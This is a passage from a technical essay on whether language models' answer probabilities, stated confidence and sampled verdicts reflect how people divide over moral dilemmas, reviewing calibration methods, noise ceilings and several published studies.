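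On ChaosNLI, calibrating a RoBERTa model on majority labels cut its calibration error against individual judgments from 27.8% to 10.6%, because the model was so overconfident to begin with. The remaining error grew steadily with the amount of disagreement, so it was largest on the contested items. Calibrating on the full distribution of judgments reduced the error to 3.2%, and a single randomly chosen judgment per item worked as well, at 2.8%. Random draws include the minority view about as often as people hold it, while majority labels leave it out.

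Even a well-chosen temperature has limits, because it applies the same correction to every case. Baan and colleagues chose $T$ on the same items they tested, which favours the method. ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the mean distance from the human distribution fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The model made fewer very large errors, but it also got fewer items almost exactly right. The average entropy difference moved from −0.26 to 0.12, which means the model went from too confident to not confident enough on average.

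In the invented example, dividing the log-odds of the answer probability by 4 gives 0.76, 0.70, 0.68 and 0.27. The mean distance from the human shares drops from about 0.20 to about 0.12. The order of the cases was already right and doesn't change. No other constant does noticeably better, because the first three log-odds are 4.6, 3.5 and 2.9, while those of the human shares are 2.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and dividing by a single number can't make the two sets match.

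| Signal | Calibration error against the majority | Mean distance from the split | Expected Brier score | Rank correlation with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.154 | 1.00 |
| Answer probability | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.209 | 1.00 |
| Answer probability, log-odds divided by 4 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.169 | 1.00 |
| Stated confidence | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.178 | 0.89 |
| Exact copy of the split | 0.23 | 0 | 0.149 | 1.00 |

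Rescaling takes the answer probability from the best calibration error in the table to nearly the worst, while it moves closer to the split.

Kohli found much the same with real data. Temperature scaling hardly changed the correlation between the majority-trained model's entropy and human entropy (0.491 against 0.487), whereas training on the full distribution raised it to 0.643. Rescaling by a constant can't fix a signal that ranks cases in the wrong order, because that takes new information about the cases. If the order is right but the values are too extreme, a modest set of human judgments may be enough to rescale them. Comparing only raw distances mixes up these two faults, so a fair comparison gives every signal the same calibration data.

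### The noise ceiling

Real studies never observe $p$. They observe the share among $n$ respondents, which varies from sample to sample with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 20 respondents and a true share of 0.5, the standard error of the observed share is about 0.11, so twenty people could easily split 12 to 8 on a case that divides the population evenly. Even a signal equal to the true share in every case would not match the observed shares exactly, and its score is the noise ceiling. On evenly divided cases, its average distance from the observed share would be about 0.14 with 8 respondents, 0.09 with 20 and 0.07 with 32.

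With 20 respondents for each of the four invented cases, even a perfect signal would differ from the observed shares by about 0.06 on average. That is as large as the probe's distance from them, so a study of that size couldn't show that the probe was imperfect. Larger gaps are safer to interpret. On the most divisive dilemmas that Russo and colleagues collected, chance alone would put a perfect imitator sampled about 32 times roughly 0.10 away from the answers of about 32 people, so most of the 0.34 gap for GPT models must be real.

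Squared distance makes the noise easier to handle. If $\hat p$ is the observed share, then

$$E\bigl[(\hat p - q)^2\bigr] = (p-q)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

With $n = 1$ this is the Brier formula again. The last term is the same for every signal, so on average it cancels when researchers compare two signals on the same respondents. They can also estimate and subtract it.

Majority labels are noisy too. Stories in the Scruples corpus have a median of eight votes, and eight people would produce a majority for Ruth only 48% of the time, tie 26% of the time, and go against her 26% of the time. This is one reason Lourie and colleagues recommend comparing distributions instead of scoring the predicted label. They also devised a way to estimate the ceiling from the votes. The method estimates how shares are distributed over the whole dataset, infers which shares could plausibly have produced each item's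 votes, and averages the score that a predictor given those shares would get. In simulations with three judgments per item, the estimate was within about 1% of the true ceiling on cross-entropy. On the Scruples stories, the estimated ceiling for F1, a common measure of label accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was only 0.68.

Entropy has a further problem, because small samples make it too low on average. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, gives the standard approximation for the bias:

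$$E[\hat H] - H \approx -\frac{K-1}{2n\ln 2}$$

$K$ is the number of labels effectively in use. With two verdicts, the bias is about −0.09 for 8 respondents and −0.04 for 20. The approximation understates the bias for very small samples. If three people were asked about Ruth, they would be unanimous 26% of the time, and the entropy of their answers would average 0.68 instead of 0.99. A model with the correct entropy would therefore look too undecided. When the number of votes varies, as it does on the forum, cases with few votes also tend to look more settled than they are, so researchers could mistake a signal that responds to a post's popularity for one that tracks disagreement.

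Noise from having few judgments per item also lowers correlations. Kohli drew small samples from the 100 judgments per item in ChaosNLI and correlated their entropy with the entropy of the full set. The correlation was 0.44 with 3 judgments, 0.74 with 10 and 0.85 with 20. A confidence signal that reaches a correlation of 0.4 in a study with three judgments per item might therefore be almost perfect.

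The available corrections for small samples give different results. Inoshita estimated what share of an emotion classifier's error was unavoidable on a dataset with about 3.4 judgments per text. The estimates ranged from 38% to 103% depending on the method, and the upper figure would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible score. He recommends reporting the range. He also splits the annotators into two groups, one for estimating the best possible score and one for scoring the model, because an estimate based on the same votes that score the model partly reflects chance variation in those votes.

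The simplest solution would be to ask more people, but that costs money. Jiang and colleagues propose asking two or three people for a rating on a scale instead of asking many people for a verdict. On sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, scoring five models against such ratings ranked them in the same order as scoring them against 100 verdicts per item. This may work less well for moral cases. If people rated how acceptable Ruth's answer to the landlord was, a middling average could mean that everyone found it slightly dubious, or that half thought it was fine and half thought it was a lie.

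## Answer probabilities on moral dilemmas

The answer probability of 0.95 in Ruth's case came from one prompt, with one pair of letters in one order. Swapping the letters or rewording the question can change the number a lot. To compare the model with 100 people, a researcher has to decide which prompts to use, which replies count as "acceptable", and whether the model may reason in writing before it answers.

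### From a prompt to a probability

The prompt should make the model give its verdict in its first token. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) shows the model two short descriptions of wrongdoing, asks which is morally worse, and tells it to respond with only a number. *Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2025) uses dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed, where "Case 1" kills one group of people and "Case 2" another. It starts the model's reply with "Case", so the next token is nearly always "1" or "2", and then applies softmax to the logits of those two tokens alone.

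Across their 32 models, the two digits received 0.984 of the probability on average, so ignoring all other tokens has little effect. In Ruth's case, the letters A and B received only 0.80, and the replies that made up the other 0.20 could end in either verdict. The true probability of "acceptable" would be 0.96 if all of those replies ended in that verdict and 0.76 if none did. Softmax over the two letters gives 0.95, which is correct only if the other replies would split between the verdicts in the same proportion as the letters.

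Words cause more trouble than letters, because many words express the same verdict. Suppose the model may answer in its own words and gives 0.30 to "acceptable", 0.25 to "fine" and 0.35 to "wrong". Comparing "acceptable" with "wrong" puts the model slightly against Ruth, at 0.46. Counting "fine" as the same verdict as "acceptable" puts it on her side, at 0.61. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, handle this by adding up every reply that means the same thing:

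$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c(a)} p(s \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the scenario, $a$ is a possible action, and $c(a)$ is the set of token sequences that express a choice of $a$. They call the sum the action likelihood. It has only a few terms when the answers are single letters, but far too many to list when they are whole sentences.

The question also comes in many versions. Scherrer and colleagues used three templates, one asking for a letter, one asking the model to repeat the action it chooses and one asking it to compare the two actions, and showed each with the actions in both orders. That makes six versions $z$ of every scenario, and they average over them:

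$$\bar p(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{6} \sum_{z} p(a \mid z(x))$$

As they point out, nobody knows how users would phrase the question, so the analyst has to choose a distribution of wordings. Equal weights are one choice, and another could give a different answer.

### Sampling estimates the same number

Scherrer and colleagues estimated the action likelihood by asking each model repeatedly and taking the share of replies that expressed action $a$. This share approaches the true probability $p(a \mid x)$ as the number of replies grows. They collected 10 replies for each version of an ambiguous scenario, which gives a standard error of about 0.14 per version when the true probability is 0.75. Pooling all six versions reduces the error to about 0.06.

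Repeated sampling estimates a model's answer probabilities only at a temperature of 1. The temperature divides the logits, as in temperature scaling, so a lower value increases the lead of the more probable verdict. At a temperature of 0.4, a model that gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.75 will output "acceptable" 94% of the time. At 0, it will do so practically every time.

This makes some published figures hard to interpret. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models about 200 random posts from the forum r/AmItheAsshole, 15 times per post, at a temperature of 0.4. They measured the entropy of the verdicts on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all five possible verdicts came up equally often. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043 and DeepSeek V3 averaged 0.157. DeepSeek's figure is what a split of about 93 to 7 between two verdicts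 on every post would give. A temperature of 0.4 turns a 75–25 split into roughly that, so the low entropies may be due as much to the temperature as to the models.

The sampled share also need not agree with the model's stated split.

### When an average of 0.55 means nothing

Suppose the researcher asks the model about Ruth twice. The model gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.95 as option A and 0.15 as option B, because it tends to choose A regardless of the content. The average is 0.55, which exactly matches the human split.

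Scherrer and colleagues' entropy measures can expose this kind of coincidence. The entropy of the averaged probability has two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_z H(p_z) + \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_z \text{KL}(p_z \,\|\, \bar p)$$

$Z$ is the set of question versions, and $p_z$ gives the model's probabilities under version $z$. The first term is the average uncertainty within a single version. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the probabilities differ between versions, and Scherrer and colleagues define a model's consistency as 1 minus this term. In the example, the total entropy is 0.99, of which 0.45 is uncertainty within a version and 0.54 comes from swapping the options.

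*Do large language models rank moral values?* cites studies in which human moral judgments also shifted with the order and wording of scenarios, and calls it unsettled whether the effect is larger in language models. Its prompts use both orders, which has become standard practice.

Refusals can also produce a false 0.5. Scherrer and colleagues told reluctant models not to answer with statements like "I am a language model", dropped any remaining invalid replies, and set the probability to 0.5 if a model gave no valid reply to some version of a scenario. This treats a model that won't answer as evenly divided. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), which tests models on 640 variations of who should survive an accident, asks again up to ten times until it gets a valid answer. This avoids the false 0.5, but it scores a model that refuses nine times and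 then picks a side the same as one that picks that side immediately.

### Verdict first or reasons first

If a model gives its verdict before its explanation, the explanation can't affect the verdict's probability, because the model computes each token only from the text before it. If the explanation comes first, the verdict token mostly repeats a conclusion the model has already written down.

Imagine that the model writes a paragraph about Ruth before choosing a letter. In 70 runs out of 100 the paragraph concludes that she did nothing wrong, and the letter A then gets a probability of 0.99. In the other 30 it concludes that she misled the landlord, and A gets 0.01. Someone who reads the probability after a single run will see a model that is almost certain, in one direction or the other. The quantity worth comparing with people is the average over everything the model might have written:

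$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid r, x)$$

Here $r$ is a piece of written reasoning, and the result is about 0.70. Estimating it requires repeatedly sampling whole replies. This is the only option for models that always reason before they answer, since they give no verdict before the reasoning.

The order of the verdict and explanation also affects the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 and had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B say who was at fault: the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. On 100 of the original posts, they compared asking for the verdict first with asking for the explanation first. The verdict changed in 22.8% of cases, ranging from 13% for Claude to 30% for Qwen. For comparison, when they ran the same prompt three times on the full collection, the verdicts differed between runs for 8.3% of posts.

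The two percentages aren't strictly comparable. The 100 posts contained equal numbers of GPT-4.1's four verdicts, whereas in the full collection more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party. Those verdicts are by far the most stable, so the 100 posts would probably show more random variation than the full collection. On the other hand, three runs have more chances to disagree than two, so if 8.3% of posts produce a disagreement among three runs, any two runs will differ on only about 5.5%. The effect of order is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

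When the models explained first, their verdicts of "everyone" or "no one" rose from 15.2% to 20.5%. This shift may not be due to deliberation, because moving the same instructions into the system prompt, the field where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5% of verdicts without adding any deliberation. That move made the models more inclined to blame one party. Four reasoning models also changed 19.4% of their verdicts across the same kinds of prompt.

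When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models only the post, with no instructions to judge, more than half of the verdicts differed from the original ones. Verdicts against the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of the replies contained no verdict. A second model sorted the free-form replies into categories, which adds some error. People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel usually write something closer to the post alone than to a forced choice between letters, so answer probabilities may describe a situation that users rarely meet. A forced verdict can also leave out a conflict that the model would identify if asked. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) found this with two models that checked facts against mixed evidence.

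### MoralChoice, an early survey without vote counts

In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues applied their method to 28 models, including GPT-4 and an early Claude. Their survey, MoralChoice, has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 high-ambiguity ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life.

For the low-ambiguity set, GPT-4 wrote the scenarios, three paid annotators judged whether one action was clearly better, and a majority vote decided which scenarios stayed. For the high-ambiguity set, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios by hand, had another OpenAI model generate 2,000 more in the same style, and reviewed them for duplicates and incoherence. "High ambiguity" therefore means that a scenario was built with two options that both look bad. Neither label measures how people split between the two actions, and people might be nearly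 unanimous on some high-ambiguity scenarios.

On the low-ambiguity scenarios, most models gave a high probability to the action the annotators preferred. The exceptions often involved games or sport. For example, at least 7 of the 28 models strongly favoured dealing themselves better cards from the bottom of the deck. On the high-ambiguity scenarios, most models were uncertain, but this only partly supports answer probability as a measure of disagreement, because some of the uncertainty must come from the wording. The entropy measures show that most models were fairly certain within any single version of a question, and many were inconsistent across versions. Ruth's 0.55 in the earlier example likewise came from the order of the letters.

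Seven models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2, kept a clear preference even on ambiguous scenarios, with an average entropy of 0.7, or roughly an 80–20 split. GPT-4, the Claude models and PaLM 2 also agreed closely about which action to choose. All four, for example, refused to assist in the mother's suicide. The correlations between their probabilities were at least 0.75, while their correlations with the open models were 0.28 or lower. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences is the cause, but they had no base models to compare because every model in the survey had gone through some fine-tuning.

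A model's 80–20 split between two answers to a question about assisted suicide could be too confident or not confident enough, and there is no way to tell which without polling people.

### Average preferences on trolley problems

Kwon and colleagues had human data to compare with, from the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars. They gave 32 open models 1,000 scenarios for each of nine contrasts, such as younger against older people, or more people against fewer. They measured uncertainty in three quantities, where $p$ is the model's probability for "Case 1" in one scenario and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over scenarios:

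$$\underbrace{H(\mathbb{E}[p])}_{\text{total entropy}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(p)]}_{\text{conditional entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

A model that gives one of two answers a probability of 0.5 in each of two scenarios has a total entropy of 1 bit. All of it is conditional entropy, because both answers are equally likely in each scenario. A model that gives that answer 0.99 in one scenario and 0.01 in the other also has a total entropy of 1 bit, but its conditional entropy is only 0.08 bits. The remaining 0.92 bits are mutual information, which measures how much the verdict depends on the scenario. Only conditional entropy measures how evenly a model splits its probability between the answers in a typical scenario, so it is the part relevant to human disagreement.

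Confidence depended more on the model than on the contrast being tested or how far people agreed about it. Most Gemma models were very sure of their choices and most Llama models were not, whatever the scenario was about. People in the Moral Machine data strongly preferred to save more lives but were much less decided about whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most of the models were about equally confident on both questions.

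Kwon and colleagues then tried to make the models less sure by applying dropout while the models were answering. Dropout, which developers normally use only in training, randomly switches off a share of a model's attention weights, the numbers that set how much each token draws on the others. With 10% of the weights switched off, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to human preferences. Llama 3.1 70B's distance from them, for example, fell from 0.703 to 0.550. Seven models moved further away and one stayed where it was.

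They interpret this as evidence that reducing overconfidence improves alignment with people, but their entropy figures don't support that very well. Dropout raised total entropy and mutual information but barely changed conditional entropy. The models' verdicts therefore depended more on the scenario, but the models were about as sure of a typical scenario as before. Perhaps the models had tended to choose the same case number regardless of its content, which would have kept total entropy low, and dropout weakened that tendency. The entropy figures are compatible with this explanation but can't confirm it.

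The distance compares average preferences, not how answers split on each item. For each of the nine contrasts, Kwon and colleagues estimate how much an attribute, such as being young, changes a character's chances of survival on average over many scenarios. They do this for people and for the model, and the score is the straight-line distance between the two resulting lists of nine numbers.

A model can get a perfect result on such a score while doing badly on every case. Suppose 75% of people spare the younger group in each of 100 scenarios. A model that is certain to spare the young in 75 of them and the old in the other 25 has the same average preference. Its average distance from the human split is 0.375, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always choosing the young.

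To check individual cases, Kwon and colleagues also asked three people about 100 of the scenarios they had put to Qwen3-1.7B, the model whose score improved most. The mean squared difference between the model and the average human choice fell from 0.369 to 0.263 with dropout. Three people can only produce shares of 0, a third, two thirds or 1, so this is weak evidence of how well the model tracks a 55–45 split.

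### Against counted human verdicts

The Moral Dilemma Dataset has a split of human verdicts for every item. Russo and colleagues asked ten models for a verdict followed by a short explanation, and measured each model's distance from that split at temperatures of 0 and 1. They also pooled the verdicts of all ten models into a "council".

| Model | Mean distance at temperature 0 | Mean distance at temperature 1 |
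|---|---|---|
| Council of all ten | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| DBRX Instruct | 0.38 | 0.34 |

Every model did better at temperature 1, as expected, because a model that always gives the same verdict can't reflect disagreement among people. The improvement ranged from 0.03 for Qwen to 0.12 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

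These distances are less impressive when compared with two trivial strategies. Because the dilemmas are spread evenly over the levels of consensus, the average consensus is about 0.75. A model would therefore be off by about 0.25 on average if it always sided with the majority, and by about the same if it answered 0.5 to everything. At temperature 1, the council, o1 and o3-mini did slightly better than these strategies, GPT-4o-mini matched them, and the other seven models did worse. All ten models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

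At temperature 0, a model that always gave the majority verdict would score 0.25, and none of the ten did. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.34, so it must have taken the minority side on many dilemmas, about 18% of them if its minority answers were spread evenly over the levels of consensus.

The averages combine settled and contested cases, on which the models performed very differently. Russo and colleagues found that models matched people well when more than 90% of people agreed. When people were split almost evenly, the council's distance rose to about 0.30, not much better than the GPT models' 0.34. A model that gave the same verdict every time would be off by about 0.5 on these dilemmas, so the GPT models did vary their answers, but much less than people did. Always answering 0.5 would have done much better than either, with a distance of around 0.09, most of it sampling noise.

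Some of this might come from details lost when GPT-4o-mini rewrote the posts. In a check reported in the published version of the study, one group of people read the original posts, another read the rewritten ones, and both answered questions about who had done what. The groups agreed on 86–92% of the answers. This makes it less likely that missing details explain a gap of 0.34, although a small detail can matter a lot in a close case.

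Telling a model to answer as a forum user of a certain age, gender or political leaning didn't help. Its distance was 0.27 or 0.29, depending on how the researchers chose the profiles. Changing the values in the prompt helped. Russo and colleagues counted which values people mention when they explain verdicts on a topic, drew a few of these at random for each query, and told the model to judge by them. The average distance fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and from 0.31 to 0.05 on low-consensus dilemmas.

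The distance of 0.05 is surprisingly low. Even if a model's probability for "acceptable" exactly equalled the observed human share on an evenly divided dilemma, its share across 32 independent samples would still be off by about 0.07 on average by chance. A well-matched probability therefore probably doesn't explain the 0.05. And even if the 0.08 holds up, the extra variety comes from the prompts. If a model answers "acceptable" when told to value autonomy and "unacceptable" when told to value honesty, those answers don't show that its own answer probability is near 0.5.

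### Do uncertain models pick out divided people?

A model whose probabilities are too extreme might still be least sure about the cases that divide people most. *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) comes closest to testing this. The study used 600 items from DailyDilemmas, a collection of everyday moral problems. Each of 200 participants recruited online answered "yes" or "no" to 300 dilemmas, including ten with near-universal agreement as an attention check. That gives nearly 100 answers per dilemma, far more than the forum datasets usually have.

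The researchers put the same dilemmas to DeepSeek-V3 and recorded its probability of answering "yes". The model's uncertainty clustered at the extremes, while human uncertainty was generally higher and more evenly spread. They sorted the dilemmas into three groups by the model's probability (below 33%, between 33% and 67%, and above 67%) and looked at how divided people were in each. Large differences in the model's probability didn't reliably correspond to similar differences among people. They describe the correlation between human and model uncertainty as low but don't give a number for DeepSeek in the text.

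Deng and colleagues also timed the participants. People took longer over dilemmas that divided the group, with a correlation of $R = 0.18$. Deng and colleagues call this moderate and take it as a sign that disagreement between people and hesitation within a person are somewhat related. The link is weak, since a correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the variation. This fits the earlier evidence that a case can split a population even when few individuals are torn.

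Finally, they trained small models to imitate the participants, using BERT, an older language model that classifies text instead of writing it. They trained a group model on the choices of 120 participants, then continued training it separately on individual participants' answers to make individual models. The group model predicted about 59.5% of choices correctly. Nobody can do much better than that on a question that splits people 55–45 without knowing who is answering. The individual models correctly predicted 63.4% of their own person's choices, compared with 60.2% for the group model.

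The researchers compared the entropy of these models' outputs with the entropy of the participants' answers and found rank correlations of 0.01 and 0.13. The paper is unclear about which model scored 0.01. According to the text, the group model scored 0.01 and the individual models 0.13. According to the figure caption, the model scored 0.01 before fine-tuning and 0.13 after it. If the text is right, training on the choices of 120 people taught the group model almost nothing about where people disagree. If the caption means a BERT model with no training on moral choices, one would expect a score of about 0.01. The two accounts agree if "before fine-tuning" means before the training on a single person, but the caption doesn't say so.

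Even the better score, 0.13, is low. Each dilemma has nearly 100 human answers, so noise in the human data can't explain the low score, as it could in datasets with three judgments per item. The difference between 0.13 and 0.01 may not mean much either. If Deng and colleagues calculated the scores on their 120 held-out test dilemmas, each has a standard error of about 0.09, so both could easily be measurements of the same weak relationship.

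## Stated confidence and stated estimates of how people divide

A researcher can also skip the probabilities and ask the model in words how sure it is of its verdict on Ruth, and how many of 100 people who read the story would call what she did acceptable. A model could say without contradiction that her conduct was acceptable, that it is 85% sure, and that 55 of the 100 would agree. Confidence can also be lower than expected agreement. Someone may be only 60% sure that eating meat is acceptable while knowing that nearly everyone around her eats it without questioning it.

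A survey can check the estimate of 55, but it is much less clear what would make the 85% correct. The model might mean that its verdict is probably right, that it would give the same verdict tomorrow, or that most people would agree. In the last case, calibration to the majority is the appropriate test. Scoring the 85% against a human share of 0.55 assumes that a speaker should become less sure as disagreement grows, which is a proposal about how models should talk. People don't always talk that way. For example, participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment often felt certain about divisive dilemmas.

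A researcher can also ask for a separate estimate for each population, such as Reddit commenters, Americans and Japanese people, if they divide differently over Ruth. Asking about the model's own certainty does not allow this.

### Why the numbers are round

People write "90%" and "8 out of 10" far more often than "83%" or "7.6 out of 10", so a model trained on their writing probably does too.

Sampling at a low temperature makes the clustering worse. Suppose that for Ruth's case the model gives 90 a probability of 0.40, 85 a probability of 0.30, 80 a probability of 0.20 and 70 a probability of 0.10. The average is 84.5, but at a temperature of 0 the model always writes 90. It would also write 90 for a case where it gave 90 a probability of 0.70 and spread the rest over lower numbers. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities before rescaling them, it would write 90 for Ruth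 53% of the time. A researcher who can see the token probabilities could use the average, which changes smoothly from case to case, but a study that records one reply per case gets only the round number.

### Ratings on 31 trolley problems

Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, mainly studied which neurons respond to moral prompts, but they also saved the model's written answers. Their 31 trolley problems all set five lives against one. Fifteen vary how the trolley is diverted, from pulling a lever to bribing a bystander, and the other 16 vary who the people are, for example five strangers against the user's sibling. The model answered each problem once, at a temperature of 0.5, and every reply included a confidence rating out of 10.

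Nineteen replies recommended sacrificing the one person and one recommended doing nothing. The other 11 set out arguments without giving a verdict, often concluding that the decision depends on one's values, but still gave a rating.

| Rating out of 10 | Replies with a verdict | Replies without a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 11 | 7 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 |

It's hard to say what a rating of 8 means when the reply gives no verdict. But every rating below 8 came from a reply without a verdict and every 9 from a reply with one, so the ratings partly reflected how committed the reply was.

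The model's stated confidence still doesn't closely match human disagreement. One of its three lowest ratings was for a problem that set five members of the user's family against one stranger. People who would pull the lever to save five strangers would presumably also pull it to save their own family, so the model's low confidence here is odd. Dasdan and colleagues suggest that words about identity may activate features associated with less committed answers, or that training may have taught the model to be cautious about choosing between named groups. Their data can't distinguish these explanations.

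The 31 replies show that a model can give a high confidence rating without giving a verdict. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because a second reply to the same problem might have been different. At least six of the 11 replies without a verdict were borderline, and the coding relied on AI assistance without an independent human coder. The study also had no human respondents, so the ratings can't be compared with how people divide. Even with human respondents, the ratings couldn't have shown which problem was more contested in 192 of the 465 possible pairs (41%), because both problems had the same rating. Eighteen of the 31 ratings were an 8.

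### Three ways to ask

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's confidence survives a change in the format of the question. They used five small Qwen2.5 models and 3,000 factual and mathematical questions, and asked for confidence in three ways:

- as a whole number from 0 to 100
- as one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
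- as a decision to answer or pass, where a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs 2 and a pass scores 0

The standard for a stable measure, set before the experiment, was a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats. The number and the label correlated at 0.13, the label and the decision at 0.25, and the number and the decision at −0.07.

These low correlations partly reflect how little the answers varied. The models wrote 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, and a decision to answer or pass has only two values, so 0.60 would have been hard to reach in any comparison involving the decision. But the answers also contradicted each other directly. If a model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

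$$p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$$

This is positive whenever $p$ is above two thirds. At 90% confidence, the expected score is 0.7 points for answering and zero for passing. Yet models passed in 26.8% of the cases where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

Larger and newer models may be more consistent, and the questions had right answers, unlike Ruth's case. Still, if three ways of asking a model its confidence on trivia give nearly unrelated results, one prompt on a moral dilemma is weak evidence of how sure it is. Studies of moral judgment already vary the order of the options, and it would help to vary the format of the confidence question too.

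Ghosh and colleagues also found that stated confidence, once calibrated, stayed near the models' average accuracy. This kept its calibration error low, but it separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. A model could do the same on moral cases by writing 75% after every verdict, whether about Ruth or the birthday dinner.

### Offering a coin flip

*Who Gets the Kidney?* measures indecision without asking for a number. People and models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and in one version they could flip a coin instead. The patients varied in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. They differed in one respect in nine of the 14 pairs and in several in the other five. Nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each completed the series 60 times at a temperature of 1.

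Without the coin, 17% of human answers went to the patient who was less popular overall. Depending on the model, 0.2% to 6% of answers differed from that model's usual choice. On a separate set of pairs that earlier researchers had designed to divide people, most models often preferred the patient that most people had not chosen.

When flipping a coin was an option, people chose it at a fairly even rate across the pairs, while the models rarely chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped the coin more often than the other models, but still substantially less than people did. Three models became slightly more willing to flip it when prompted without a memory of their earlier answers. Even then, the models flipped it either every time or never on a given pair. Gemini 1.5 Pro flipped it every time on two pairs in which the patients differed only in how much they drank, and DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B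 did so on one such pair.

The models might have avoided only the coin option, so the researchers tried four others: that both patients deserve the kidney, that neither does, that the two are too similar, and that more information is needed. The models rarely chose any of these, although the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The coin is an imperfect measure of human uncertainty too, because someone may be quite sure that both patients have an equal claim and that a lottery is the only fair way to decide. People also used the coin evenly across cases, which suggests that they weren't choosing it mainly where they disagreed most. It probably reflects hesitation within a person more than the split between people.

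The researchers addressed this by fine-tuning four open models, which means training them further on a small set of examples. They took 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained the models on 30 of each person's decisions, and tested them on the remaining ten. Before training, none of these models ever flipped the coin. Afterwards, a substantial share of their answers were coin flips, and they predicted people's choices more accurately. Qwen 3 14B did best, with its accuracy rising from 45% to 66% when the coin was an option. A small neural network trained only on these decisions reached 67%, so most of what the language model gained could be learned from the table of patients alone.

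The study concludes that the models learned to be indecisive without learning when people are. More than 60% of the models' coin flips fell on decisions where the person had chosen a patient, and the models didn't flip in more than 75% of the decisions where the person had. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompt described the patients but not the person deciding. If 30% of people would flip the coin for a particular pair of patients, a model that also flipped it 30% of the time would match the population exactly, yet 70% of its flips would fall on people who had made a choice. To find out whether the models learned when people hesitate, the researchers would have to compare the models' and people's rates of coin flipping for each pair.

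### Asking for the split directly

The simplest way to get a model's estimate of how people divide is to ask for it. In *Bridging the Gap*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of texts that annotators had judged for hate speech, offensive language or abuse. The models gave either a single label, a list of individual votes such as [0,0,1,1,0], or a pair of probabilities such as [0.7, 0.3]. Some prompts also described the task as subjective and asked the models to consider the views of people from different backgrounds.

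Those prompts helped the models predict the majority label, but the models still struggled to reproduce the disagreement among annotators. Worked examples, including ones chosen because annotators disagreed about them, often failed to bring out the full range of human judgments.

It is hard to judge from these texts how this would carry over to Ruth's case. Annotators were unanimous on 86% of the conversations in the abuse data and 69% of the tweets in the hate speech data, so a model could score well there by expecting agreement. They were unanimous on only 42% of the offensive tweets, but each tweet had five annotators, so the closest their votes can come to a 55–45 split is 60–40. Later sections compare stated splits with repeated sampling and answer probabilities.

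### Training the number to follow disagreement

If models report disagreement poorly when asked, developers can train them to do it better. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a probability for each possible label. The training method samples several replies to the same prompt and scores each by how closely its probabilities match the share of annotators who chose each label. It then shifts the model toward the replies that score above the group's average.

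They measured closeness with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. In Ruth's case, where people split 55–45, the distance is about 0.18 for a stated split of 75–25, 0.37 for 92–8, and 0.47 for 98–2. The results on ChaosNLI cover a similar range, although its items have three labels.

| Training | Mean distance from annotators | Agreement with the majority label |
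|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 60% |
| Rewarded for the majority label | 0.477 | 70% |
| Rewarded for matching the shares | 0.192 | 74% |
| The same, with extra weight on contested items | 0.181 | 77% |

Rewarding the model for predicting the majority label made it better at guessing the majority but worse at estimating how people divided, while rewarding it for estimating the shares accurately improved both. The gains were smaller on recordings of emotional speech, where the distance fell from 0.640 to 0.544.

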